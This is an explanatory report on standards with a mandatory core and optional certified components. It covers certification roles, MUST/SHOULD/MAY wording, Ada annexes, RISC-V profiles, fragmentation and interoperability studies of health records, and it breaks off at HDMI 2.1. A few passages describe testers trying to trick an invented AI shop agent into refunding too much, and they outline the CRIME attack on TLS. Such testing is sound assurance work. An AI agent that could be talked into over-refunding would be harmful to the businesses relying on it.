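# Safety standards with a mandatory core and optional certified parts

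## What is a standard with a mandatory core and optional certified parts?

A standard is a document that sets out agreed rules or characteristics for a product, a service or a way of working. Some standards have a mandatory *core*, which every product that claims to meet the standard must satisfy, and *optional components*, which makers may leave out. An outside body may test and certify each optional component separately. Two products can therefore claim to meet the same standard but differ in what they do and in how much of it has been checked.

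Computing standards have long used this design. In *Variability in Specifications*, Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal (2005) advised editors at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, on the problems that optional parts can cause. The design is now relevant to AI products because a single AI system can have functions with very different levels of risk.

In an invented example, an online shop buys an AI agent for customer service. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, not only by producing text. The agent always chats with customers. The shop can also switch on payment tools for issuing refunds, a memory that carries over what each customer said last time, and the ability to write and run code, for example to pull an order history from a database. A committee writes a standard for such agents. Its mandatory core covers chat. The agent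 must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and must never show one customer's order to another. Payments, memory and code are optional components.

### Who writes, tests, certifies and accredits

The usual formal definition of a standard comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It mainly requires that a standard be written by consensus and approved by a recognised body. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes the definition in full.

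*Conformance* means meeting the requirements of a standard, whether or not anyone has checked. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the vocabulary for checking. It defines the demonstration that a product meets stated requirements and the statements people issue based on that demonstration, but it does not define conformity itself.

For the shop's agent, the committee, as author, might write a requirement that the agent never refund more than the customer paid. A tester then sends the agent several hundred refund requests, some honest and some crafted to trick it, and reports what happens. A certifier reviews this evidence, decides whether it is enough and, if it is, issues the certificate. An accreditor examines the certifier, not the agent. Accreditation is a formal finding that the certifier is competent and impartial in a particular kind of assessment. A scheme owner decides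 which requirements the scheme covers and how the others must check them.

ISO/IEC use the term *certification* only for a statement by a third party, someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. When the maker issues the statement, it is a *declaration*. Checks by a hired consultant under the maker's control still count as the maker's own. According to the Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a supplier may test and inspect its own product but may not certify it.

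One organisation can fill several of the other roles. ISO/IEC allow a certifier to own the scheme it works under. For AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, one company writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). Schellman, the first of those auditors, gathers the audit evidence (Schellman, 2026).

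Every certificate has a *scope*, meaning the exact versions, functions, settings and surroundings it covers. The agent's scope might be version 4.2, chat only, in English, with memory off, on the shop's own website. A change to any of these may take the agent outside the scope. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certifier can also suspend a certificate for part of its scope, so an agent certified for chat and payments could have its certification suspended for payments but keep it for chat. A certificate does not, by itself, give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

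Buyers also need to know whether the certifier examined the organisation or its product. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, which closed in January 2026), notes that people mostly associate certification with management-system standards such as ISO 9001, where the certificate concerns how an organisation runs itself. In AI, the British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies organisations' management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, and in October 2026 it added a separate test of finished chatbot applications, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A shop that sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate learns something about the maker's management, but not whether this particular agent refunds too much.

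### "Mandatory" and "required by law"

The core is mandatory only for makers who claim conformance. A maker who ignores the standard breaks no law unless a government has made it a legal requirement. *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s guide to its rules on product requirements, distinguishes a *technical regulation*, which a product must meet to be sold legally, from a *standard*, which is voluntary. Governments often turn a standard into law by including its requirements in a regulation. Buyers could also make a standard mandatory in practice, for example if every large retailer refused uncertified agents. Some developing countries have complained at the WTO about private standards with that kind of effect.

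Standards under the EU's AI Act fall between mandatory and optional. The Act sets broad legal requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses and leaves much of the detail to standards. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that nobody has to follow those standards, but a provider who does gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume the provider meets the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the finished standard, and the presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. For EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI providers, Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption and 14 October as the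 date of entry into force, but the presumption still depends on the Official Journal reference.

A legal duty can also depend on one optional function. A plain customer-service agent probably falls outside the Act's high-risk list. Adding a function that reads emotions from customers' voices could bring it inside, because the list includes emotion recognition. Some high-risk systems must undergo a third-party assessment before they can be sold. Biometric Update reports that the EU has moved the deadline for this group of requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

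### Three designs that share the word "tiered"

People use "tiered" for at least three different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion about certificates starts here.

In a *modular* design, the maker can add any of the optional components to the core. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal describe modules as groups of related features that makers can generally implement independently, although one module may depend on another. They would reserve the word for features substantial enough that a buyer would want to know about them before paying. Under a modular standard, the shop could buy an agent with chat alone, chat and payments, or chat and code. Three independent options allow 2³ = 8 different conforming agents, and ten allow 1,024.

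A standard can limit how much certified products vary by using profiles and conditional requirements. A *profile* is a named, fixed selection of parts for one kind of use. For example, "retail support" might mean the core plus payments and memory. A *conditional requirement* applies only to products with a certain capability. For example, a maker may leave payments out, but any agent that can move money must meet the payment rules. A *vendor extension* is a feature that the standard does not define, such as an ability to haggle over discounts, so the standard has no test for it.

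In a *nested* design, each tier contains everything in the tier below. The lowest tier is the core and the highest is the whole technology. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal give the example of SVG, a format for graphics on the web, which came in Tiny for phones, Basic for handheld computers and Full for desktops. The agent's standard might have Bronze for chat, Silver for chat with memory, Gold for those two plus payments, and Platinum for everything, including code. That makes four kinds of product, which any buyer can rank. But the design is rigid. A shop that wants refunds but no memory, for privacy reasons, cannot buy a Gold agent, and an agent with chat and excellent payment controls but no memory would still rank as Bronze.

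*Assurance levels* measure how thoroughly somebody checked a claim. For the claim that the agent never refunds more than the customer paid, the certifier might only read the maker's documents at the lowest level. At a middle level, a tester runs a fixed list of refund requests. At the highest level, specialists with access to the source code and the agent's instructions spend weeks trying to persuade it to refund too much. The claim, the agent and its functions are the same at every level. Assurance levels are best known from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computing products.

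A badge marked "Level 3" is ambiguous. A higher level on a nested scale means that more functions are covered, while a higher level on an assurance scale means there is more evidence about the same functions. An agent's top assurance level for chat gives the shop no evidence about how it handles payments.

Some existing scales are hard to classify. Pouget and Zuhdi describe IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. It assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk a failure would pose. The level determines both the measures developers must take and the performance the system must reach, so the scale combines rigour and function. IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency in autonomous systems, has five tiers of what a system must disclose to users, auditors and the public. These tiers are not linked to a risk assessment, and the standard gives makers little guidance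 on which tier a given use requires.

Authors can also combine designs, which quickly increases the number of possible certificates. Suppose certifiers check the agent's core at one of three assurance levels, and each of the three optional components is either absent or checked at one of three levels. There are then 3 × 4³ = 192 possible certificates. With this multiplication in mind, Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal asked editors to examine each pair of such choices together and write down any limits on combining them.

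### Why authors leave parts optional

iSHARE's *RFC058* gives an unusually plain account of the motives. It is a proposal to add optional specifications to a set of rules for organisations that share data, rules that had until then bound all participants alike. As the framework took in more kinds of service, its authors concluded that some specifications were useful only to participants with more advanced needs. Their first candidate was a function for handling delegated permissions automatically. Making it optional would spare service providers the work of building something they would never use, and participants could take it up later if their needs changed. The proposal keeps legal and operational rules mandatory, on the ground that a participant can clearly declare whether it has implemented a technical specification, and that the effects of leaving one out are easier to contain.

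Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal argue that when a specification is too large for many makers to implement whole, dividing it into well-targeted profiles may actually help products work together. That seems right to the extent that makers would otherwise each implement a different part of the specification.

A standard in parts also lets the scheme owner match spending on checks to the risk each part covers. The WTO notes that third-party certification tends to cost more than a supplier's declaration, and that some governments reserve it for cases where the risk of harm is high enough. Carnahan and Phelps write that a declaration suits products whose failure would do little damage, or markets where penalties and recalls work. The maker of the shop's agent could pay for deep testing of refunds and issue its own declaration for chat, while a maker whose agent has no payment tools would not have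 to pay for payment tests.

The need for consensus also leads committees to make requirements optional, because a member who would block a requirement will often accept it as an option. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal describe a mild form of this, in which a working group knows that products will vary and that users will need to find out how, but still chooses not to require uniform behaviour. The disagreements are deeper in AI. Pouget and Zuhdi found European standard setters reluctant to set any threshold of acceptable risk to fundamental rights, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority.

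Tests for different functions also mature at different speeds. Pouget and Zuhdi report that by early 2024 the European Commission's research body had examined eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. Some measures have settled since. BSI's test for chatbot applications can cover correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality, which are all properties of text. A committee could build a core for chat from measures like these now and leave payments and memory as options until its members agree on how to test them. The drawback is that the functions with the least settled tests, which may well be the riskiest, would be outside the core.

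### Divergence and unearned trust

iSHARE's own advisory board was wary of the proposal and wanted the authors to use options as little as possible. Its concern was *fragmentation*, the divergence of products under one standard until they no longer work together or buyers can no longer compare them. Even in the proposal's favoured example, a participant that relies on the optional function must first find out whether the other side has it. The shop would face a version of this if it designed its returns process around one agent's memory and then switched to another conforming agent that had none. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal accept that variability complicates interoperability as a general rule, but they object only to variability beyond what a good trade-off needs. How often real standards overshoot that point is an empirical matter, and the design alone does not settle it.

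The other worry is *false assurance*, which is more confidence in a feature than the evidence behind the certificate supports. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element can't justify confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The shop would make a similar mistake if it read a certificate for chat, concluded that the agent was safe, and switched on refunds.

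A buyer who reads the scope correctly can still misjudge the product, because an unchecked part may alter a checked one. Engineers call it *non-interference* when an added or unchecked part cannot invalidate what the certifier established about the rest. For example, the quality of the coffee doesn't affect the safety of a coffee pot's cord. Memory in an AI agent is different because it typically adds earlier conversations to the text the agent uses to compose its next reply. If a shop turns on memory after certification of chat alone, its chat function is no longer the one the certifier tested.

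## How do technical standards specify and test their optional parts?

A standard with optional parts has to define what happens when a product with an option has to work with a product without it. It also needs a way for makers to state which options they have built, and a way for laboratories to test those and skip the rest. Internet and telecoms engineers developed most of the methods now in use. The programming language Ada and the processor design RISC-V show how these methods work together and where they fall short.

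### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs (requests for comments), and many of them take their requirement words from RFC 2119, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that a maker may ignore the item for a valid reason, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks an item as optional. For the online shop's customer-service agent, a committee might write that an agent MUST tell customers they are talking to a machine, SHOULD hand over to a person on request, and MAY issue refunds.

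SHOULD is difficult to test. A laboratory can't fail a product for ignoring a SHOULD, because the maker may have had a good reason, and the memo doesn't require the maker to record it. In practice, a SHOULD can become optional while buyers assume it is required.

Under the definition of MAY, a product without an option must be prepared to work with a product that has it, though perhaps with reduced functionality. A product with the option must also be prepared to work with one that lacks it, except for the feature that the option provides. If one email program can request read receipts and another can't send them, the message should still arrive. The rule covers only what two products do through the core, so it doesn't help a shop whose returns process depends on the optional feature.

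Bradner also asked authors to use MUST sparingly, only where a requirement is needed for products to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. He warned that ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD can have very subtle effects on security, and that most implementers will not have shared in the experience and discussion behind the specification.

These words label single requirements. A standard's *conformance clause* sets out which requirements a product must meet before its maker can claim conformance. For options, the clause usually relies on what ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999), a standard for testing Ada compilers, calls an "optional requirement". A product may omit the option, but it must meet the requirement to comply with that option.

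### Declaring, negotiating and registering options

A laboratory can't choose its tests until it knows which options a product has. Telecoms engineers created a standard form for this information, the *protocol implementation conformance statement* (PICS), under the ISO/IEC 9646 series of testing standards. Unlike the declaration of conformity in the previous section, a PICS lists what a product contains and doesn't assert that the product meets the standard.

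A protocol implementation conformance statement (PICS) is a table with a row for each capability. The standard sets the status column (mandatory, optional or conditional), and the supplier fills in the support column. A condition such as "if row 4 is yes, row 9 is mandatory" could require an agent that can move money to have a refund limit. The standard can also require at least one option from a group.

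The laboratory first checks on paper that the standard allows the combination of answers in the completed table, then uses the table to select tests. If the supplier answered "no" for refunds, the laboratory skips the refund tests. This saves money, but it lets the supplier largely determine what the laboratory examines. If the agent has a refund function that the supplier forgot to list, the laboratory won't run the refund tests.

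Products can also exchange such lists themselves. When a browser opens a secure connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, it sends the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The server picks a method from that list and must not respond with an extension the browser didn't offer. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools, also starts with an exchange of capabilities. Through this *capability negotiation*, each side learns what the other claims to support, but not how well it supports it. Negotiation also requires a live exchange, so it can't be used for a file that is opened ten years after it was written.

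Negotiation only works if both sides use the same name for the same feature. If two makers use the number 42 for different extensions, their products will misread each other's messages. A registry prevents this by recording who has taken which number. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) runs the registries for internet protocols. Some ranges of numbers are first come, first served, others need an expert's review or a published standard, and some are for private use with no coordination. A registry entry therefore shows that a number is taken, but it is not generally evidence that anyone tested the feature.

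For years, makers gave experimental features unregistered names that began with "X-". This caused trouble when some of the features became popular, because products then had to recognise both the old name and the official one. In 2012 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the RFCs, advised designers of new protocols to stop using the prefix.

A receiver that gets a message with an extension it doesn't recognise can ignore the extension or refuse the whole message. Ignoring it is fine if the extension is only a hint, but dangerous if it restricts what the receiver may do. Suppose one agent sends another an approval for a £50 refund, with a new extension that means "only after a manager agrees". An older agent that ignores the extension will pay the refund without waiting for the manager to agree.

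The digital certificates that identify websites mark each extension as critical or non-critical. Software must reject a certificate that contains a critical extension it doesn't recognise, but it may ignore an unfamiliar non-critical one. The extension that limits which domains an issuer can vouch for is critical, because software that ignored it would trust the issuer for every site on the web. New critical extensions are adopted slowly because older software rejects any certificate that contains them.

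Even a rule that software must ignore options it doesn't recognize needs testing. Some web servers wrongly refused connections from browsers that offered unfamiliar TLS values, which made new options hard to introduce. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a remedy called GREASE, in which browsers routinely include meaningless reserved values. A faulty server then fails immediately, while its maker is still likely to be paying attention, rather than years later when someone introduces a real option.

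### Ada's core and annexes

The US Department of Defense commissioned the programming language Ada, and for years it required any Ada compiler used in its programmes to be tested. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. Every Ada compiler must support the core language. Six Specialized Needs Annexes, lettered C to H, are optional and cover systems programming, real-time systems, distributed systems, information systems, numerics and high-integrity systems.

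The Ada Rapporteur Group's *1.1.3 Conformity of an Implementation*, the conformance clause in the Ada Reference Manual, lets a compiler conform to any number of annexes or to none. A compiler must provide every capability in an annex to conform to it, but one that provides only half of an annex can still conform to the standard as a whole. AdaIC's *1.1.3 Conformity of an Implementation with the Standard*, an annotated edition of the same clause, explains that the standard allows partial support for an annex but not conflicting support.

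The Ada Reference Manual restricts how compiler makers can name the features they add. An added feature can share a name with a feature in an optional annex only if it follows the annex or does less than the annex requires. For example, Annex D defines a library called Ada.Execution_Time for measuring how much processor time a task has used. A compiler can omit this library or supply part of it, but it can't use the name for a library that measures something else. The manual also advises makers who extend the standard libraries to put the new material in separate "child" units and leave the original unit unchanged.

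Another rule covers programs that use a missing part of an annex. The compiler must either identify the problem before the program runs or raise an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, when execution reaches the missing feature. The programmer therefore learns that something is missing instead of silently getting wrong results. However, while an error on a programmer's screen wastes a few minutes, an exception in the control software of a moving aircraft could be a disaster. I still think this rule is stronger than Bradner's, because it deals with the missing feature itself.

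Under the final draft from ISO/IEC (1999), the laboratory tests every compiler on the core, and on an annex only if the compiler's maker has declared conformity to that annex. The laboratory adapts the test suite to that declaration. The maker runs the adapted suite privately, then again with laboratory staff present, and the compiler must pass every test in it. A senior officer of the maker also signs a statement that the company knows of no intentional deviation from the language standard. A central authority then reviews the report and countersigns the certificate, which must name the annexes tested.

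The suite contains both correct and incorrect programs, because a compiler must reject programs with errors that the manual requires it to catch. An earlier ISO/IEC draft required the suite to be modular, so that laboratories could test annexes separately, and recommended that the suite's documentation list any untested language features.

The procedure has limits that a buyer might miss. The laboratory tests one copy of the compiler, on one configuration of hardware and software, with one group of option settings. The test report must record those settings, but ISO/IEC does not list them among the required contents of a certificate. Makers can extend a certificate to closely related machines by declaration. Reviewers judge whether the claim is reasonable using general knowledge of the computer market, without an in-depth analysis. If a compiler fails, only the client receives the report.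 According to the published ISO/IEC standard, certification means only that the process found no evidence of non-conformity.

Old validation reports show how much a "pass" can leave out. One report from DTIC, the US defence department's technical archive, covers an early Ada compiler that passed 1,815 of the suite's 2,162 tests and failed none. Another 66 tests had been withdrawn, and 281, or 13% of the suite, did not apply to that compiler. An October 1995 report, also from DTIC, includes a validation certificate and a section on unsupported Ada 95 features, with entries for real-time and object-oriented programming. Object-oriented programming is part of the Ada 95 core, so the certificate seems to have been issued under special conditions for the test suite, which was new at the time.

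Support for an annex can also depend on another product. GCC's *14 Specialized Needs Annexes* (2025) lists GNAT, a free Ada compiler, as implementing all the annexes. For distributed systems, however, GNAT generates only part of the necessary code, and a separate product, PolyORB, provides the communication software. GCC describes PolyORB as deprecated and expects other technologies to replace it eventually.

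### RISC-V and the RVA23 profile

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a list of the basic operations a processor can carry out and the pattern of bits that stands for each. Its smallest common 32-bit base has 40 instructions. They add, compare, move data and jump to another part of a program, but don't multiply. Multiplication is an extension, as are floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions and very large numbers) and vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. RISC-V International, the association that maintains the design, ratifies the standard extensions.

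The designers also set aside bit patterns for custom extensions and promised not to use them for future standard extensions. A custom instruction that uses these patterns can't conflict with a standard instruction, but it can conflict with another maker's custom instruction, because no registry divides the patterns among makers. RISC-V also has no general equivalent of Ada's rule on missing features. Many processors raise an exception on an instruction they don't support, but the base specification doesn't define what happens with patterns reserved for future standards.

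This freedom suits the maker of a washing machine, who picks one chip and compiles all the software for it. It is much less convenient for a publisher of operating systems or phone apps, who compiles a program once for people with many different chips. The publisher can give up speed and use only the instructions that every chip has, ship several versions, or write code that checks for each extension and uses a slower alternative when the extension is missing.

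RISC-V International responded with a series of profiles. RVA23, which it ratified in October 2024, is for 64-bit processors that run full operating systems. It requires the 64-bit base, multiplication, floating-point arithmetic, compressed instructions, bit manipulation and several smaller extensions. It also requires the vector extension and the hypervisor extension, which helps a processor run several operating systems side by side. Both are large extensions that were optional in the previous profile, RVA22. A publisher that targets RVA23 can use vector instructions throughout and drop the slower alternative.

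RVA23 still has optional extensions, which it groups by their likely future. Some cryptographic extensions will stay optional because countries require different algorithms. Other extensions are new and are intended to become mandatory in a later profile. A third group is useful but too expensive to impose on everyone. Makers can also add custom instructions. The profile therefore sets only a minimum, and a program that uses anything beyond it must still check what each chip supports. The minimum also has a drawback for makers, because an otherwise excellent processor without vector instructions can't claim RVA23.

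A profile also needs a test suite that covers it. FACE, a standard for military avionics software, requires suppliers to test each piece of software against a named profile and set of capabilities. But AdaCore, which makes Ada compilers, reported that no version of the FACE test suite up to and including 3.2 supported software written in Ada. The FACE consortium set up a team to add that support.

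### The arithmetic of options

A standard with ten yes-or-no options allows 1,024 different conforming products. To confirm that every product works with every other, a committee would have to test all 523,776 pairs.

If each product supports each option with probability one half, independently of the rest, the probability that two products both support a given option is ½ × ½ = 25%. For a buyer who picks two products at random and needs three particular options on both, the probability of getting all three is (¼)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6%, even though all 1,024 products conform to the standard.

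The result depends heavily on how popular the options are. If each product supports each option with probability 0.9, two products share all three needed options 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. Real makers also tend to copy one another, which raises the figure. The 1.6% illustrates how quickly the chance of a match falls when makers choose independently, and is not an estimate for any actual market.

Now suppose the committee replaces free choice with three profiles, and makers choose among them equally often. There are then three kinds of product instead of 1,024, and three pairs of unlike products instead of 523,776. If only one profile includes the buyer's three options, the probability that two random products both have them is ⅓ × ⅓, or about 11%. If two profiles include them, it is ⅔ × ⅔, or about 44%. The buyer also no longer has to pick at random, and can ask both suppliers for the right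 profile.

Bundling produces much of this gain, even if makers build no more features than before. If half of all products have all three options and the other half have none, each option is as common as it was under free choice, but the chance that two products share all three rises from 1.6% to 25%. However, the committee has to guess the right bundles. If no profile includes the three options together, that chance is zero unless makers add the missing ones themselves.

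### Why separate tests miss combinations

A laboratory with ten options to test might start with the core alone and then switch on one option at a time. That takes 11 runs and covers about 1% of the 1,024 possible products. No two options are ever on together, so even if every option passes, the laboratory has no direct evidence about any of the 45 pairs of options.

Options often share data or resources, so they can cause problems together even when each works alone. TLS once had an optional compression feature. Compression and encryption each worked as intended, but in 2012 two security researchers showed that together they could reveal the secret cookie that keeps a user logged in. Their attack, CRIME, made the victim's browser send guesses alongside the cookie. A guess that matched part of the cookie compressed better, so the message became shorter. Encryption hid the message's contents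 but not its length, so the attacker could recover the cookie piece by piece.

The shop's agent could go wrong in a similar way. When tested on refunds alone, it looks up what the customer paid and never refunds more than that. When tested on memory alone, it correctly recalls what the customer said last week. With both features switched on, it might recall the customer's false claim to have paid £200 and base the refund on that figure.

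Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten options at one a day would take nearly three years. Testing every on-and-off setting of every pair takes only six runs, five fewer than the one-at-a-time plan. The laboratory assigns each option a different set of three runs from the first five, and switches the option on only in those runs. There are exactly ten such sets. Any two of them share at least one run, because five runs can't hold two separate sets of three, so every pair of options is on together at least once. The sets also differ, so each option in a pair is on at least once while the other is off. In the sixth run, every option is off.

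This plan can still miss larger groups of options. Ten options form 120 groups of three, and 30 of those are never all on in the same run. Laboratories can add runs to cover them, but the number of runs needed rises as the groups get larger. Covering a pair also only means that the two options were on together, so testers would miss a fault like CRIME unless they thought to check message lengths. Vendor extensions are even harder to test, because a committee can't plan tests for features it doesn't know exist.

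## Do optional parts and vendor extensions make practice diverge?

Products built to a standard with many options can still work together if most makers choose the same options. Whether makers do so depends partly on how much they would gain from matching their rivals.

### Why rivals match each other or don't

*Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) models the choice as a game in which two firms each pick one of two technologies. A firm earns a private benefit, b, if it uses the technology it prefers, perhaps because it owns the patents or already sells a product that uses it. It also earns a coordination benefit, c, if both firms pick the same technology, because customers value products that work together. For some firms c is negative. A market leader, for example, may lose customers once they can switch to a rival and still reach everyone they know.

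*Forking* happens when one firm wants compatibility and the other doesn't. If both firms care more about their preferred technology than about compatibility, each uses its own and the split can last. If compatibility matters more to them, one firm keeps trying to connect and the other keeps breaking the connection. In the late 1990s AOL, which ran the largest instant messaging service, blocked rival services that tried to connect to it without permission.

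Simcoe and Watson define *fragmentation* more narrowly than most people do. They use the term for cases where both firms want a common standard but each holds out for its own technology. Suppose compatibility is worth c = 100 to each firm, and using its own technology is worth an additional b = 20. If neither firm can predict the other's choice, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own technology with probability (b + c)/(2c), or 60%, and they match only 48% of the time. If b is 80, each picks its own technology 90% of the time and they match 18% of the time. Each firm's expected payoff is then 90, but if they agreed on one technology, even the firm that gave up its own would earn 100.

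Modem makers had a standoff of this kind in 1997. US Robotics sold a faster modem called X2, while a group led by Rockwell sold an incompatible one called K56Flex. A customer with one type got the higher speed only if their internet provider had bought matching equipment. By October just over half of providers had upgraded, but none of the largest had. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, announced agreement on a common standard in February 1998. Modem sales were strong after the ITU approved the standard that September.

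*Splintering* happens when many makers choose independently and none of them can fix the result alone. In the 1860s, for example, American railways used at least 23 track gauges, and a line that changed its gauge would have gained nothing unless its neighbours changed too.

### What options and extensions do to the game

Simcoe and Watson's game shows why a committee would like optional components, although it does not model them. If the ITU had ended the modem dispute by putting both X2 and K56Flex into the standard as options, both camps could have voted for it and kept their private benefits. Every modem would have conformed, but customers whose modems didn't match their provider's would still have had slow connections.

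Something close to this happened with OSI, a family of network standards that ISO promoted in the 1980s but that lost out to the internet's protocols. Telephone companies wanted networks that set up a connection before sending data, as a phone call does. Many computer makers wanted to send each packet of data separately. The committees standardised both approaches, along with a transport protocol in five classes to run on top of them. Two systems could both conform to OSI and still need a relay to exchange data.

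Vendor extensions can serve a firm that doesn't want compatibility. Critics described Microsoft's approach to web standards as "embrace, extend and extinguish". A firm using this strategy first supports the common standard, then adds features that rivals can't or won't copy. If enough customers depend on those features, the common standard stops mattering. During the browser wars of the 1990s, Microsoft and its rival Netscape added their own features to attract web developers. Sites carried "Best Viewed With" logos, and developers often wrote the same site twice.

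Microsoft's browser grew from about 3% of usage in 1996 to 90% by the early 2000s, but its extensions explain only part of that growth. Simcoe and Watson attribute much of it to Microsoft's push to have computer makers preinstall the browser.

It is hard to tell from a single extension whether a firm wants to improve its product or trap its customers. Simcoe and Watson suggest watching what the firm does over time. If rivals adopt its technology, a firm that only prefers its own technology will keep using it, while one that wants incompatibility will switch to something else.

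### How often options are to blame

Tineke Egyedi, a standards researcher at Delft University of Technology, studied why products that comply with the same standard often fail to work together. Her *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007) draws on an analysis of standards institutions, three case studies and a debate among experts. She concluded that many of the causes lie in how committees develop standards and that committees could address these causes, although some dilemmas have no easy answer. She also found that problems in writing a standard can't be meaningfully separated from problems in implementing it.

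Egyedi and Dahanayake (2003), in *Difficulties implementing standards*, looked at OSI, the document format SGML and its successor XML, and UML, a notation for drawing software designs. Their taxonomy of the causes of incompatibility includes errors, ambiguities and inconsistencies in the standards, "parallel options", and products whose functions departed from the standard. Options are therefore a recognised cause of incompatibility, but the taxonomy doesn't show that they cause more trouble than bad drafting.

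Telecoms engineers give a similar list. ETSI's *Achieving Interoperability*, a 2007 presentation from the European telecoms standards body, lists "poor handling of options" alongside unclear requirements, missing requirements and badly defined interfaces. Slides hosted by ITU add that there are too many options and that they are poorly specified. The two lists share so much wording that they probably have a common origin, so they count as one opinion. Both criticize how standards writers handle options, which is a narrower complaint than objecting to having any.

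The designers of XML went further and aimed for as few optional features as possible, ideally none. They stated this as a design goal of the standard, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 1998. SGML had a long list of optional features, including one that let authors leave out some of the tags marking where a piece of text begins or ends.

Removing every option would still leave plenty of incompatibility. Educated Guesswork's *Architectural options for messaging interoperability* describes joint testing of several internet protocols, in which an engineer who helped to standardise them took part. The testers found problems in nearly every implementation. Some makers had misread a clear specification, while others had interpreted an unclear one differently. In early 2012, engineers from both sides helped keep the first public video call between the Firefox and Chrome browsers running,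 but Firefox didn't work with Google's own video meeting service until 2018.

### Health records from certified systems

The most detailed count comes from American health records. The US government paid hospitals and doctors about $21 billion to install and use certified record systems. In the second stage of that programme, which began in 2014, a certified system had to export patient summaries in C-CDA, a format with many optional elements, so that another provider's software could read them.

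D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, contacted 107 organisations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 products, 17 of which were certified by the end of 2013. The samples described fictional patients. Reviewers inspected one document from each product, covering seven areas such as medications, allergies and test results. Although they recorded each kind of problem only once per area, they made 615 observations, about 29 per document.

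| Kind of problem | Observations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optional elements included or left out | 161 | 26% |
| Wrong or missing medical codes | 142 | 23% |
| Data organised or labelled inconsistently or wrongly | 110 | 18% |
| Incorrect data | 97 | 16% |
| Same fact written in different ways | 52 | 8% |
| Poor links between the coded data and the readable text | 45 | 7% |
| Other | 8 | 1% |

Optional elements formed the largest group of observations, but nearly three-quarters belonged to other groups. One document mistakenly paired the code for penicillin with the word "codeine". In other cases the makers had done nothing wrong. For example, the 21 documents used 12 different patterns for telephone numbers because the standard gave no testable rule for writing them.

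Only the group for facts written in different ways consists entirely of permitted variation. Together, that group and optional elements account for 35% of the observations. This figure is a rough guide to the effect of optional and ambiguous elements, because the other groups mix errors with permitted variation, and vague wording may have caused some of the errors.

A missing optional element can matter a lot to a patient. Under the certification rules, a system had to give a code for each drug but could leave the dose, timing and route blank. Without the timing, the receiving software can't remind a patient to take a pill every eight hours. A doctor who sees a blank dose also can't tell whether nobody knew the dose or the sending system never exports doses. Better receiving software won't solve the problem, because the document alone doesn't show what a blank means.

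Ten of the 21 documents passed the official validator with no errors. Several makers told the team that they had focused more on passing the validator than on what doctors needed. D'Amore and colleagues also scored the documents with a tool that one of them had built, which checks details such as medical codes and units. The average score was 63%, and the scores did not correlate with the validator's results. According to SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs*, a summary from the project behind the study, software could not read all the structured data in a randomly chosen certified document correctly and unambiguously.

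The study probably understates the problem in hospitals, since makers volunteered their samples and chose the fictional patients. It may also overstate it, because D'Amore ran a company with a commercial interest in cleaning up health data. He later argued that the industry needs a second tier of services to do this. In his view, this variation will appear under both old and new standards because medical care itself varies.

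Since then, the certification rules have changed in ways the team had recommended. The 2015 edition added tests of medical vocabulary, and certification under it produced public sample documents from 52 products. Those documents still contained barriers to exchange. ONC, the US government's health IT office, reported that nearly 40% of hospitals moved to the 2015 edition between 2016 and 2018 and that the move raised their engagement in interoperability by 18%, though more exchange doesn't necessarily mean more usable records.

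The Sequoia Project, which supports health data exchange in the US, began testing the content of exchanged records in February 2018. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* lists optionality first among industry-wide problems with that content. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a national survey, found that fewer than a third of family doctors often received outside information automatically, and even those doctors often found it hard to locate or use. None of these later figures measures optional elements separately, so they can't show whether the 26% has gone up or down.

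### HDMI 2.1 and OpenGL

HDMI is the standard for the cables and sockets that connect televisions to games consoles and other devices. Version 2.1, published in 2017, raised the maximum data rate from 18 to 48 gigabits per second. Its main new features included 4K video at 120 frames per second and variable refresh rate, which lets a screen match its refresh rate to a game's frame rate. A 4K picture has about 8.3 million pixels, so video at 24 bits per pixel and 120 frames per second needs about 24 gigabits per second, more than the older version could carry.

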